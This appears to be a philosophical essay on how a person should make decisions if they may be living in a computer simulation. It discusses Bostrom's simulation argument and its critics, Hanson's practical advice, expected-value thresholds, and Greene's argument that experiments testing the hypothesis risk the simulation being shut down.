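# How to decide when you may be living in a simulation

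## What does it mean to choose when you may be simulated?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we live in is a computer simulation and that our minds run on the same computer. Anyone who runs a simulation is a simulator, even if another civilisation is simulating them. Base reality is the level that nobody simulates. If the hypothesis is true, base reality may look much like our world or nothing like it.

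An ancestor simulation replays the simulators' own evolutionary or human history, or some variation on it, with conscious inhabitants. A partial simulation covers only some people, places or times in full detail and fakes the rest, as a video game draws only the street in front of the player. Nobody can build either kind today, but some philosophers give the hypothesis that we live in a simulation much more than the token probability they would give to Descartes' evil demon. Anyone who agrees with them faces the practical question of whether the possibility should change what they do.

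Choosing when you may be simulated requires a credence, which is the probability you give to being simulated, and some idea of how the results of an act would differ between a simulation and base reality. Philosophers have mostly worked on the credence.

### Three alternatives and a fraction

The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates an argument that he first published in 2003. He does not conclude that we are simulated. He concludes that at least one of these is true:

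- Extinction: the human species is very likely to die out before it becomes able to run ancestor simulations.
- Abstention: civilisations that do become able are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of them.
- Simulation: we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning behind this is a head count. Let f be the share of civilisations at roughly our level that go on to reach the simulating stage. Let N be the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these runs, with the ones that run none counted as zeros. Suppose that on average H people live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. Then for every civilisation there are H people who live unsimulated lives, and on average fNH simulated people whose lives replay such a history. H cancels, and the fraction of all these people who are simulated comes to

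fN / (fN + 1)

This counts lives and ignores how fast each simulation runs. With f = 0.1 and N = 10,000, fN is 1,000 and the fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The fraction depends only on the product fN, so if fN is 1, half of all people are simulated. If N stays at 10,000, f has to fall to about one in a million to bring the fraction under one per cent, which is the extinction alternative. The fraction also falls if N is close to zero, which is the abstention alternative. If neither number is tiny, nearly everyone is simulated.

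We might expect N to be large because a mature civilisation could run many simulations. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) repeats an estimate from the 2003 paper that such a civilisation, using one planet's resources, could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power. It might last millions of years and hold millions of planets. The estimate covers only minds, not the physical world around them. Bostrom thinks simulators would supply only the detail that inhabitants look at or measure, rather than compute a whole universe, and would fix any inconsistency afterwards, if necessary by editing memories.

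The computer scientist Aaronson argues in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that the simulation argument undermines itself. A simulation that our descendants run has to fit on computers inside our universe, so the simulated universe will presumably be smaller than ours. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a universe bigger than the one we see, and is therefore not our descendant. He grants that a low-resolution simulation, with distant galaxies simulated in very little detail, could avoid this problem, but he thinks the argument then loses the simple intuition that made it attractive. He seems right about the intuition. Simulated people could still outnumber unsimulated ones if partial detail is enough to fool them, but nobody can settle that engineering question now.

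The formula has a flaw that went unnoticed for years. It assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people beforehand as civilisations that never run any. Suppose one trillion people live in a civilisation that dies out without running any simulations, and ten billion live in another before it runs two ancestor simulations. Here f is a half and N is 2, so the formula gives one half as the share of people who are simulated. The actual share is 20 billion out of 1,030 billion, or about two per cent.

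Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The simpler one adds the assumption that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ in population by an astronomical factor. They work through the example of a factor of a million. If simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people before reaching the simulating stage, the others would need 100 million billion each. With a steady 20 billion people alive at a time, they would have to last some 100 million years without dying out or reaching that stage.

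Their other repair uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. If you are number one billion, any history that invents such a processor and has enough births contains exactly one person with your rank, however long that history lasts. Huge populations in histories that never produce simulations therefore no longer affect the comparison, which goes back to counting histories. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, disputes both repairs. It reports that an attempt to write them out in formal logic revealed serious errors, and it judges the corrected versions much less impressive.

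If the universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated people, the fraction who are simulated is undefined. Bostrom suggests drawing a sphere around the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, calculating the fraction inside it, and seeing what value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows. He notes that cosmologists need a method like this anyway for their theories to predict any observations in a universe so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere.

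### From a fraction to a credence

Suppose the fraction of people with experiences like yours who are simulated is 0.999. This fact about the population doesn't by itself determine how confident you should be that you are simulated. For that, you can use an indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other information about which group you belong to, your credence in being simulated should be x.

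In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) sets out the standard defence, an analogy, before attacking it. If 60 per cent of humans carry a stretch of junk DNA with no visible effect, and you haven't been tested, your credence that you carry it should be 0.6. The analogy is meant to show that your credence that you are simulated should likewise match the proportion of people who are. Bostrom makes the same point against people who say we might be an early generation, living before the simulations begin. He argues that if everyone in our position guessed that, almost everyone would be wrong.

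Even if you accept the principle, 0.999 is your credence in being simulated only if you suppose that extinction and abstention are both false. Birch writes that your overall credence must be at least your credence that both are false, multiplied by your credence in being simulated given that they are. Someone who puts 0.7 on "extinction or abstention" must therefore have a credence of at least 0.3 × 0.999 = 0.2997, close to their 0.3 credence that both alternatives are false. Most of the disagreement about p, the credence of being simulated, is about how much to doubt those alternatives.

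The indifference principle has drawn criticism. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson distinguishes five readings of it. He finds that two are false, two others are too weak to yield the conclusion, and the last yields it only with an extra hypothesis that he sees no reason to believe.

Another objection starts from how people form a picture of the world. You begin with what is in front of you, say a desk with a particular pattern of scratches, and build outwards to the town, the planet, its history and its probable future. If that future contains ancestor simulations, they will be imperfect, and none of them will contain a desk with exactly those scratches. So you can identify yourself in this picture as the person with that desk. The principle clearly applies only where simulated people have experiences exactly like yours, and ancestor simulations would almost never produce such people.

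The objection is to the phrase "experiences like yours". It does not depend on anyone feeling reassured by the scratches, and nobody does. The argument requires you to set aside what you know about the desk but keep what you know about future computing, and the principle gives no rule for which knowledge to set aside. Suppose our descendants will simulate only intelligent squid, each of whom believes that squid will one day run simulations of their own. If the fact that you are not a squid is a good reason to think you are not simulated, then the scratches on the desk look like a reason of the same kind. If it is not a good reason, then "people with human experiences" was the wrong group to count.

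A better version of the argument drops the map and uses priors, the probabilities it would be reasonable to hold before making any observations. Suppose a universe contains one original twenty-first century and nine good simulations of it, and the scratched desk is in one of the ten. Nothing about a desk makes it likelier to belong to the original. So there are ten possible worlds that differ only in where the desk is, and they deserve equal priors. Seeing the desk later favours none of them, because all ten contain that observation. Your credence in being in the original can therefore be at most one ninth of your credence in being in one of the nine simulations. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that "ours is the original history, and our descendants will run nine simulations of it" would have to assign another 450 per cent to the worlds where the desk is simulated, which is impossible.

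This also applies to the squid. A universe where humans simulate squid has about the same prior probability as one where some other creature simulates humans and misleads them about what they will simulate. The priors don't have to be exactly equal. If you think the desk is ten times more likely to belong to the original than to any given simulation, and there are a thousand simulations, the odds are still a hundred to one that you are simulated.

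Under these priors, it can't be true both that vastly many simulated people are in situations like ours and that we are not among them. A person can respond by accepting the simulation hypothesis or, equally well, by becoming more doubtful that the many simulations will ever exist.

The version has two weaknesses. First, "alike in structure" is a matter of judgement, and any two worlds are alike under a loose enough description. Second, large numbers can outweigh everything else. An outlandish universe might be a trillion times less probable beforehand than the ordinary one but contain a quadrillion simulations of your exact situation. Naive counting would favour it by a thousand to one, regardless of any objections from physics or common sense. One can resist this by refusing to treat worlds with very different numbers of observers as similar, and by giving the crowded ones a prior low enough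 to offset their extra observers. This is reasonable, but the resulting credence then depends on a choice of prior and can't be presented as the result of a neutral count.

### Does the argument destroy its own evidence?

The case for a large N rests on physics we learned in this world. If this world is a simulation, it is unclear why we should trust that physics to describe the world outside.

Bostrom replies that the three-way conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the simulation alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound, the original argument works, and one of the three alternatives is very probably true.

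Birch grants that something survives this, and asks how much. He thinks the argument oddly needs us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computing but no good evidence that we have two real human hands, because the junk-DNA analogy fails if we do have such evidence about our hands. Yet our knowledge of our hands seems at least as secure as our knowledge of what planet-sized computers could do. Birch also points out that the hardware outside the simulation could use other materials and obey other laws. This is a problem for the reply that simulated computers are as good a guide as real ones because the limits of computing are the same whatever a computer is made of.

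Taking the two cases in turn avoids the odd mixture but gives a weaker conclusion, and he shows why by changing the DNA story. You hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. There is now no obvious reason why your credence in being a carrier should be at least 0.6, because if you are a carrier, the real figure could be anything. Similarly, if we are not simulated, our evidence suggests that simulations are numerous and take few resources to run, but if we are simulated, that evidence may be worthless, and for all we know the simulators need a computer the size of a galaxy to run one person.

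Birch concludes that there is no good reason to accept the constraint on our credence. He seems right on this narrow point, because the two-case reply saves the list of alternatives but not a minimum value for p. However, failing to derive p from a formula doesn't show that p is zero, and anyone making a choice that depends on p still needs a value for it, even if that value is a very uncertain judgement.

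### What number, then?

Bostrom assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but says he tends to avoid a specific figure, partly because it would suggest a precision he does not have. He considers the evidence on the three alternatives weak, so he gives each a non-negligible probability, and he thinks many of the people who find one of them obvious are overconfident. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, cites a figure of roughly 25 per cent from the philosopher David Chalmers and attributes one of about 20 per cent to a piece that Bostrom wrote in 2005.

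The article argues for a lower number, on the grounds that prudent civilisations would avoid ancestor simulations for their own safety. A civilisation that starts one cannot be sure that it is in base reality. If it isn't, its simulation draws on the computers that run its own world, as do any simulations nested inside it. Sooner or later the load becomes too great, or somebody further down becomes nervous and shuts the simulation off.

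This is a plausible reason for some civilisations to abstain, but caution would have to be very nearly universal to lower the fraction of simulated people much, and that is a lot to infer from one argument about incentives. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 civilisations able to run ancestor simulations abstain, and the remaining one runs ten million. N is still 10,000, and with f = 0.1 the fraction is still 0.999.

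Bostrom suggests that very famous people might have an additional reason to suspect they are simulated, though it would barely raise their credence. Simulators who run partial simulations could prefer world-historical figures and fill in the crowd with extras that take little computing power and have no experiences. If everyone assigns 0.7 to extinction or abstention, a janitor's credence is 0.2997 when simulated janitors outnumber original ones by a thousand to one, and a president's is 0.3000 when simulated presidents outnumber original ones by a million to one. Fame would make a real difference only if it also gave the president some reason to doubt extinction and abstention.

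### When the credence matters

Aaronson says that if nobody could ever tell whether we live in a simulation, he would add the question to his list of worries as number 4,385. He says the question would be meaningful to everyone if the answer had consequences for how we should live or what we should expect to see. Consequences for how we should live are enough for a decision, and they can be stated exactly.

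The chance that you are simulated matters to a choice only if the act has different consequences in a simulation and in base reality, and you care about the difference. Brushing your teeth prevents toothache either way, so the chance doesn't affect whether you should do it. Whether distant galaxies contain real stars does differ, but for most purposes nobody cares. Two people who think a simulation equally likely can therefore reasonably act differently if one cares about something a simulation would take away and the other doesn't.

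Now let an act gain a in base reality and lose b in a simulation, both compared with not doing it. Its expected value is (1−p)a − pb, so the rule is to take it when

(1−p)a > pb

which is the same as p < a/(a+b). Imagine a machine that will reveal at midnight which case you are in, and then give you three days of pleasure if this is base reality or one day of equally intense pain if it is a simulation. Here a = 3 and b = 1, and the threshold is p = 0.75. At p = 0.3 the bet is worth 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8 and you should switch the machine on. At p = 0.9 it is worth 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and you should leave it off.

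The example shows why the step from fraction to credence needs care. Someone who took 0.999 straight from the formula would refuse the bet, while someone who first set aside 0.7 for extinction and abstention would accept it by a wide margin. A precise p is often unnecessary, since anyone with a credence between 5 and 60 per cent would also accept.

If an act would bring some benefit in base reality and change nothing in a simulation (b = 0), it is worth doing at any p short of certainty. So a person who thinks an act would be pointless in a simulation, but not harmful, still has reason to do it. The opposite case is an act that would bring a small benefit in base reality and a terrible loss in a simulation. With a = 1 and b = 99, the threshold is one per cent, so even a sceptic about the simulation hypothesis would have to take the possibility into account.

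In practice, the hard part is estimating b. Its size, and even its sign, depend on what the simulators want and how they would react, and we know almost nothing about either. If you think an act is equally likely to please them, with a gain of 10, or to annoy them, with a loss of 10, the expected b is zero and you are back to acting on a alone. This is roughly why Bostrom expects so little to change. He says that, to a first approximation, we should do what we would do if we were not simulated. He regards the practical advice that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001 as possibly sound but weak, and partly offset by other considerations. *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), an exchange that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel put online, includes the similar view that the practical importance is perhaps slight at first but could grow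 as people learn to reason about why advanced civilisations would create simulations.

### When the choice is itself evidence

So far we have assumed that p stays fixed while you deliberate, which is doubtful for some choices. Suppose our civilisation becomes able to run ancestor simulations and has to decide whether to do it. Going ahead would suggest that civilisations like ours generally do, which would raise the probability that one of them is simulating us. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* credits the philosopher Preston Greene with noticing that this makes the decision unstable. The inclination to create simulations and the probability of being simulated depend on each other, so the expected value of creating simulations changes as we become more inclined to do it. Theories of rational choice disagree about how to treat evidence that comes from the choice itself.

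A causal decision theorist chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Running a simulation can't cause us to have been simulated all along, so they use the same p for both options and apply the threshold rule unchanged.

Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that would be the best news about the world, so you estimate p, the probability that you are simulated, separately for each option. If running simulations would be evidence that we are simulated, and being simulated is bad for us, that is a reason not to run them, even though refraining wouldn't change whether we are simulated.

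In policy-level reasoning, you choose the rule that does best when all your copies follow it. A copy is any other being whose decision process matches yours, so that it chooses as you do. In the machine example with a = 3 and b = 1, suppose you know that there is one of you in base reality and three in simulations, all facing the same switch. If all four switch it on, the original gains 3 and the simulated copies lose 1 each, so the total is zero if you care about all four equally. If you instead use the indifference principle to judge which one you are, you get p = 0.75, which is exactly the threshold. The two methods agree here because the number of copies is fixed and each copy's payoff depends only on where that copy is. They can give different answers when the original's choice determines how many simulations there will be, or when the original's act reaches far more people than any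 simulated copy's could.

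## Does self-interest recommend living differently?

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) argues that self-interest recommends living differently. Hanson thinks people who might be simulated should care more about the present and less about others, try to be dramatic, important and good, and stay on good terms with celebrities. His advice is meant for people with no specific evidence that they are simulated.

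### From today's simulations to tomorrow's

Hanson starts from preferences that most people already have: to live longer, to avoid pain, to see others do the same, to be well thought of, and to have influence. He doesn't ask what people ought to want. "Self-interest" is a slightly loose name for these preferences, since some concern other people.

Hanson then has to guess what simulators want, so he looks at the simulations people run now and why they run them. Some of our descendants would simulate the past to learn what happened, or how history would have gone under other conditions. Others, perhaps the vast majority, would do it for the stories. He admits that the future mix of simulations will differ from today's in ways nobody can foresee, so he treats today's as only a rough guide.

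Simulating everything in full detail would take a lot of computation, so Hanson expects simulators of history to model some parts more finely than others. Engineers do the same when they simulate a vibrating aeroplane wing, computing the parts that bend most in the finest detail. He also expects simulations with real people playing a part to have edges in space and time. Most of his advice depends on these limits. If every simulation reproduced the whole of human history exactly and ran on indefinitely, its inhabitants would have almost nothing to reconsider, apart from any hopes of influencing or impressing people outside.

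His example is a party at the turn of the millennium. Somebody in the future wants to attend it, so the simulators create a single evening, with the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the visitor decides to wander the city instead, the simulators may erase the partygoers and replace them with people in the streets. A partygoer who knew all this and wanted to live as long as possible would discourage anyone from leaving and make sure everyone had a good time. They would also have little reason to save for a retirement they will never reach, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, who are not part of the simulation.

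As Hanson says, nobody knows anything that specific about their own situation. His advice applies to us only where the various simulations we might be in would, on average, shift a decision in the same direction. Some of his recommendations meet that condition more easily than others.

### Living for today

The argument for living more for today assumes that few simulations last through all of human history. If so, your world is more likely to end soon than it would be if you were certainly in base reality. Hanson adds that this is true even if you are very unsure how long a typical simulation lasts. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size depends on how likely you are to be in a simulation and how long simulations tend to last.

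Suppose saving for retirement costs you 4 now and pays 10 if the world lasts until you retire. You think there is a 0.3 chance that you are in a simulation and, if you are, a 0.5 chance that it will end before you retire. The chance of losing the 10 is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. That is well above 4, so saving is still in your interest.

With a credence of 0.3, saving is the better choice whatever you assume about termination. Even if every simulation ended before its inhabitants retired, the expected payoff of saving would be 7. Saving becomes a mistake only if the chance of losing the 10 exceeds 0.6. You would have to put your credence in being simulated above 0.6 and think that well over half of simulated people never reach retirement. The discount also shrinks over time. If you reach retirement, your credence in being simulated should have fallen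 from 0.3 to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, because you have outlived many of the simulations you might have been in.

A plan with a burden of 9 and a benefit of 10 is worth doing, but not if the chance that you are in a simulation lowers the expected benefit to 8.5. Schwitzgebel's *1% Skepticism* (2017) describes a close call from his own garden. He was sitting with a book by Borges when he noticed grass sprouting among the daisies. He models reading as worth 2 at once and 1 later, and weeding as worth −1 at once and 4 later, so each comes to 3. He then allows a one per cent chance that he is radically wrong about his situation, perhaps because he is dreaming or in a short simulation, and supposes that in half of those cases the later benefits never arrive. Reading is then worth 2.995 and weeding 2.980, so he read.

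If we use 30 per cent instead of one per cent, the same calculation gives 2.85 for reading and 2.40 for weeding, so reading Borges would win on a few more afternoons. But if the long-term value of weeding were 4.6 instead of 4, weeding would still win, by 2.91 to 2.85.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, thinks that anyone who takes the simulation hypothesis seriously should give a substantial share of their credence in it to small or brief simulations. Like Hanson, he argues from the simulations we run now. We run many small scenarios as games and scientific projects, but hardly ever simulate billions of individuals. Climate models cover the whole planet but represent people only as aggregates.

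Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a simulated person is probably in a large simulation, because large simulations would hold more people even if small ones were far more numerous. If there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, the large ones would still hold a thousand times as many people as the small ones. He holds this view tentatively, and would still give at least a 10% chance that we are in a small simulation if we are simulated at all.

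The head count is a good reason to doubt that your simulation has a small population, but a poor reason to doubt that it will end early. Suppose simulators run the whole Earth once for a full century and a thousand times for today alone. Of the 1,001 simulations that contain today, all but one end tonight, and each has the same number of people. If the thousand one-day simulations are instead spread evenly over the century, only about one day in 36 has a short simulation, and you are probably in the long one. So someone who expects termination soon needs a reason to think that simulators are especially interested in the present. Hanson suggests that they prefer pivotal periods, which would be such a reason if we had grounds to believe that he is right and that our own period is pivotal.

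### People who may not be there

Hanson also recommends caring less about the rest of the world, on the premise that simulators save computing power on people far from whoever interests them. They might generate these people's behaviour from statistics or replay it from stored records. Some "people" in a crowd might be very simple programs that wiggle and mumble, like film extras. If you care less about such figures than about real people, you should care less about how you affect people who may be among them.

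Chalmers doubts that the extras could be simulated with so little computation. Suppose simulators cover only New York, and someone there remembers a long video call yesterday with a friend in California. The simulators had to produce the friend's half of the conversation, and a crude model would be easy to detect. The friend also mentions other friends, who turn up on other calls. Before long the simulators need detailed versions of most people on Earth. Schwitzgebel answers that the simulation needn't be perfect, because the simulators could repair inconsistencies afterwards and rewrite memories. Chalmers sets this aside as a separate worry, since a being who can rewrite your memories can deceive you whether or not you live in a simulation.

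If your credence that you are simulated is 0.3, and you accept Chalmers's one in ten chance that a simulation is small, then the chance that a distant stranger doesn't exist is at most about 0.03. A gift that would be worth 10 to that stranger is still worth at least about 9.7 in expectation, so the discount is a weak reason to keep the money.

Story (2023) uses an even smaller number in *The Garden of Simulated Delights*. He thinks anyone who finds the simulation argument plausible should put at least 0.1 per cent on living in a significantly incomplete simulation. He imagines a person who can't decide between going to a bar and writing a promised letter to a lonely cousin. In such a simulation, the universe might end very soon, the cousin might have no mind, or the promise might be a false memory. Story suggests that this should perhaps decide the matter in favour of the bar. He is right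 that a 0.1 per cent chance can break an exact tie, but it won't change most people's decisions about a promise to a lonely relative, because few of them are that undecided.

The cousin raises a harder problem than distance, because we can also doubt whether people we deal with directly are conscious. Whitnall (2020), in *A Survival Guide for Living in the Simulation*, considers someone who learns that the world is simulated and feels free to steal ice cream and play loud music at midnight. He points out that this person knows that at least one simulated being, themselves, is conscious. Other people behave in equally complex ways, so they are probably conscious too, and being simulated doesn't make their suffering matter less. Chalmers adds that convincing human behaviour may be impossible without consciousness.

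Neither point proves that everyone is conscious, but a small doubt justifies giving other people's interests only slightly less weight. If you are 97 per cent confident that your neighbour can suffer, the expected harm of keeping them awake all night with loud music is 97 per cent of what it would be if you were certain, so you still have a good reason not to do it.

Schwitzgebel also shows that the doubt doesn't always favour selfishness. In *1% Skepticism* he assigns a probability of 0.998 to another person's existence and 0.995 to the future arriving as expected. Suppose you were indifferent between 10 units of benefit for yourself in later life and 10 for a friend this afternoon. With these probabilities, your own gain is worth 9.95 and your friend's 9.98, so helping your friend is the better choice. Saving and building a career mostly bring benefits in the long term, while kindness often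 helps people soon, so Hanson's advice to live for today partly offsets his advice to care less about others.

Treating other people's existence as doubtful also does harm if you are in base reality. Schwitzgebel once ended a philosophical conversation with his dying father by telling him that he had about a 99.8 per cent chance of existing. Schwitzgebel felt that this distanced them, and he has had trouble forgiving himself.

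### Holding the simulators' attention

Much of Hanson's other advice is about giving simulators a reason to keep you, or your world, running. Each recommendation depends on a guess about what they like:

- If they prefer pivotal people and events, you should raise your estimate that the events around you are pivotal, and try to take part in them.
- If they want entertainment, you should be entertaining. Tastes change, so Hanson recommends the features that good stories in most cultures share, among them humour, violence, sex and heroism.
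- If they play characters themselves, usually pick famous ones, and end the simulation when they stop enjoying it, you should keep famous people happy and interested in you.
- If they favour worlds that resemble their own recorded past, you should want your world to look as though it will lead to rich and powerful descendants, because theirs did.

He also considers simulators who stop once too many inhabitants have worked out that they are simulated, which is a separate danger.

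The advice about famous people fits a possibility that Bostrom describes in his FAQ, that simulators run the extras in a partial simulation only while they interact with the key figures. An extra who wanted more life would then have a reason to spend more time with famous people. However, the advice depends on several guesses all being true. Suppose your credence in being simulated is 0.3, a fifth of simulated people live in worlds with visiting players, and a tenth of the celebrities in those worlds are players. The probability that a celebrity you meet is a player is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006. Even if the celebrity is a player, your conversation also has to be what stops them from quitting.

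Taking part in pivotal events could shorten your life, because the simulation might end soon after them. For this reason, Hanson himself suggests trying to keep an interesting event from ending. In Story's example, simulators who want to study a nuclear war or an AI takeover that will happen tomorrow would have little reason to continue once they had seen it. A person near such an event is less likely to be dropped halfway through, but more likely to be in a simulation that ends when the event does. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

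Being entertaining has a similar problem. A researcher who wants to know how an ordinary town developed might restart the simulation without a resident who acts outrageously to please an audience. Suppose a dramatic life loses you 1 unit of wellbeing through lost friends and injuries, whether or not you are simulated. You also gain 10 units if you are watched by simulators who want drama, or lose 10 if you are watched by simulators who want an undisturbed record. If your credence that you are simulated is 0.3, you should expect to benefit from the drama only if the share of simulated people watched by the first kind exceeds the share watched by the second by more than about 33 percentage points. If the shares are 60 and 20 per cent, your expected net gain is 0.2 units. If they are 40 and 20 per cent, you should expect to lose 0.4 units.

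Simulators' possible motives probably don't cancel out completely, but we can't tell which behavior they favor overall. Schwitzgebel thinks rival motives roughly cancel for extremely remote possibilities. For every unlikely deity who would reward him for weeding, he can imagine another who would punish him for it, and he sees no reason to think either is more likely. This argument doesn't rule out Hanson's advice, because Schwitzgebel separates credences of one in 10⁵⁰ from credences of one in a thousand, and Hanson's simulators belong with the second. Hanson also has a reason to expect an imbalance, since people today make so many imaginary worlds for fun. But this is weak evidence about what entertains people whose technology can create conscious minds, and even weaker evidence about whether they would notice one particular person trying to be interesting.

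This objection applies less to the advice to live for today. No motive that simulators might have would make retirement savings more valuable than they would be in a stable base reality, so the possibility of being in a simulation is a reason to value them slightly less.

A higher risk of death also gives you no reason to act unless some act would lower it. Schwitzgebel recalls descending towards New York in turbulent fog and putting his chance of dying in a crash at perhaps one in a million. He then thought that he had about a one in a thousand chance of being in a short simulation, and that many such simulations would end soon. He concluded that a sudden end was far more likely than a crash, but he saw no way to prevent either, so he did nothing. Hanson would say that he could have been more entertaining, but that helps only if the simulation has an audience that likes what it sees.

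### Simulators who reward and punish

Hanson's last suggestion is to live in a way the simulators would find praiseworthy, in case they enjoy playing a moral God. You would have to work out what morality such people share, and he jokes that they probably don't emphasize humility much. Bostrom finds it conceivable that simulators would reward people for their conduct, possibly with an afterlife in another simulation or at another level of reality. He thinks it's a little more plausible that they would judge people by familiar moral or religious norms, because they might be descended from humans who held those norms.

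This recommendation conflicts with the earlier ones. A simulator with ordinary moral views would be unlikely to praise someone for neglecting strangers because they might be extras, or for becoming violent to keep an audience interested.

Bostrom's 2003 paper applies the thought to the simulators as well, in a passage that first appeared as a footnote in a 2001 version, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*. Suppose civilisation A is in base reality and simulates B, which in turn simulates C. The people of C may worry about how B will judge them, and the people of B have the same worry about whoever might be simulating them. A has no simulators, but its people can't be sure of that, so they also have to consider that someone may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral criteria. Bostrom concludes that even the civilisation in base reality may choose to behave ethically. The result could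 be a universal ethical imperative that it is in everybody's interest to respect, even though no one can enforce it on the civilisation in base reality.

Even a small credence could make this matter. Cheating a business partner might gain you 1 if it goes unpunished but lose you 99 if a moralising simulator punishes it, the same stakes as in the earlier case. Cheating would then be against your interest once your credence in that simulator exceeds one per cent, provided that simulators who would reward cheating are much less likely.

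But the reasoning gives people an incentive to please their simulators, which means being ethical only if the simulators reward ethical conduct. If they reward obedience or spectacle, people have an incentive to provide those instead. Fearing punishment also doesn't by itself cause anyone's simulators to punish them. B has to watch C and spend effort judging it, and will do this only if B cares how C behaves or believes that its own simulators want it to judge C.

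The state of our world is some evidence against simulators of this kind. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel points to tooth decay and the Holocaust, and argues that beings able to create a world could probably have made easy improvements to it. For example, they could have given Hitler a heart attack without anyone thinking it a miracle. He concludes that if we are simulated, our simulators look cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. Any fear they have of their own simulators doesn't seem to make them treat us well. Chalmers also suspects that any creator of our world is at best morally imperfect. But he notes that having a creator might raise our hopes of an afterlife as well as our fear of a sudden end. Simulators who ignore suffering while a simulation runs could still reward or punish us afterwards, but nothing we observe suggests that they will.

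### Bostrom's verdict on daily conduct

Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations are weak and partly outweighed, and his own practical advice is to brush your teeth, get enough sleep, and be kind to other people and animals. He allows that the simulation hypothesis may have many weak or subtle implications for how to live, but adds that they deserve even less weight because the hypothesis may be false.

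He doesn't list the considerations that outweigh Hanson's, but his verdict seems right for someone with a credence around 0.3. Such a person should save slightly less than they otherwise would and has no clear reason to befriend a celebrity. Someone with a credence of 0.9 who also expected most simulations of the present to end within a few years would have to change much more, starting with the retirement fund. In the example above, if more than two thirds of those simulations ended early, the chance of losing the fund would exceed 0.6.

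When asked how the simulation argument has affected his life, Bostrom mainly mentions his research on the long-term future, where the argument limits what a person can consistently believe. He says the effect on his private life has been more subtle: a deepening humility and a somewhat wider spiritual outlook.

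## Is it dangerous to find out?

Hanson mentions that simulators might stop a simulation once too many of its inhabitants realise they are in one. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) uses a narrower version of this worry to argue against a kind of experiment that physicists have already proposed. He also warns that a civilisation might overload its simulators' computers by building ancestor simulations of its own. Either could lead to termination, meaning that the simulators end the simulation early.

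### The case against testing

The argument against experiments has five steps:

- If we live in an ancestor simulation, there is a good chance that the simulators run it for research, to learn how history would have gone under other conditions.
- This research works only if simulated people behave as unsimulated people would have behaved in the same circumstances.
- Proof that we are simulated could change the course of our history, and an unsimulated civilisation could never obtain that proof.
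- Simulators may well stop a simulation that has become useless to them.
- An experiment that might supply the proof therefore puts our world at risk, and the knowledge isn't worth it.

Greene first considers how many simulations each purpose requires. Someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few, while someone who wants to know what caused it needs a vast number with different starting conditions, to look for trends. People today seem about equally interested in simulations for research and for entertainment, so he assumes that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment. This count is uncertain, because a popular entertainment simulation could have millions of customers who each want their own copy. But the argument needs only a substantial chance that we are in a research simulation.

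The fourth step relies on current programming practice. Programmers usually find it simpler and safer to stop a faulty program and restart it than to let it modify itself. Greene admits that advanced programmers may not follow this practice. He also makes an exception for simulations built to study what people do when they find out they are simulated.

The last step is to compare the possible results of a test. Greene thinks testing the simulation hypothesis is like checking whether a gun is loaded by playing one round of Russian roulette. If the gun doesn't fire, you have weak evidence that it is empty, but if it does, you die proving it was loaded. Finding no sign of a simulation would tell us very little, because simulators could program any pattern of observations, including one with no flaws. Finding a sign would be informative, but it is also the result that might get us terminated.

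Greene compares this with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Its safety reviewers concluded that its collisions posed no threat. He says that if they had found even a 0.001 per cent chance of a catastrophe, the research should have continued only if it promised extreme rewards and someone had shown that no safer research could bring similar benefits.

### Looking for the grid

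Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the universe. They calculate how the strong nuclear force acts in volumes a few femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre) across, using a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous space and time. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) suppose that our universe is a much larger calculation of this kind, run on a cubic lattice with the method that needs the least computation, and work out what we might notice.

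On a cubic grid, moving along a row of points differs from moving diagonally, so the relation between a particle's energy and momentum depends on the direction it travels. The effect is negligible at ordinary energies and grows as the particle's wavelength approaches the grid spacing. Cosmic rays are therefore the best place to look, because they are the most energetic particles we can observe.

Standard physics already predicts a limit on the energy of cosmic rays that reach us from far away. Above a certain energy, protons crossing space collide with microwave radiation left over from the early universe and lose energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible ways to detect other civilisations' technology, puts the limit at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. If the simulation used a coarse enough grid, the limit would vary with the direction of travel, and the arrival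 directions of the most energetic rays would show the symmetry of a cube.

Observers see cosmic rays become rarer near the predicted energy limit. Beane and colleagues infer that any grid must have a spacing of about 10⁻¹² femtometres or less, because a coarser grid would have cut the rays off at a lower energy. If the spacing is much smaller than that, the ordinary limit takes effect first and hides the grid. So the test could reveal only a grid with a spacing close to the largest the data allow. Beane and colleagues also concede that all but the very earliest simulations would probably use improved methods, which also hide most of the other signs of a grid.

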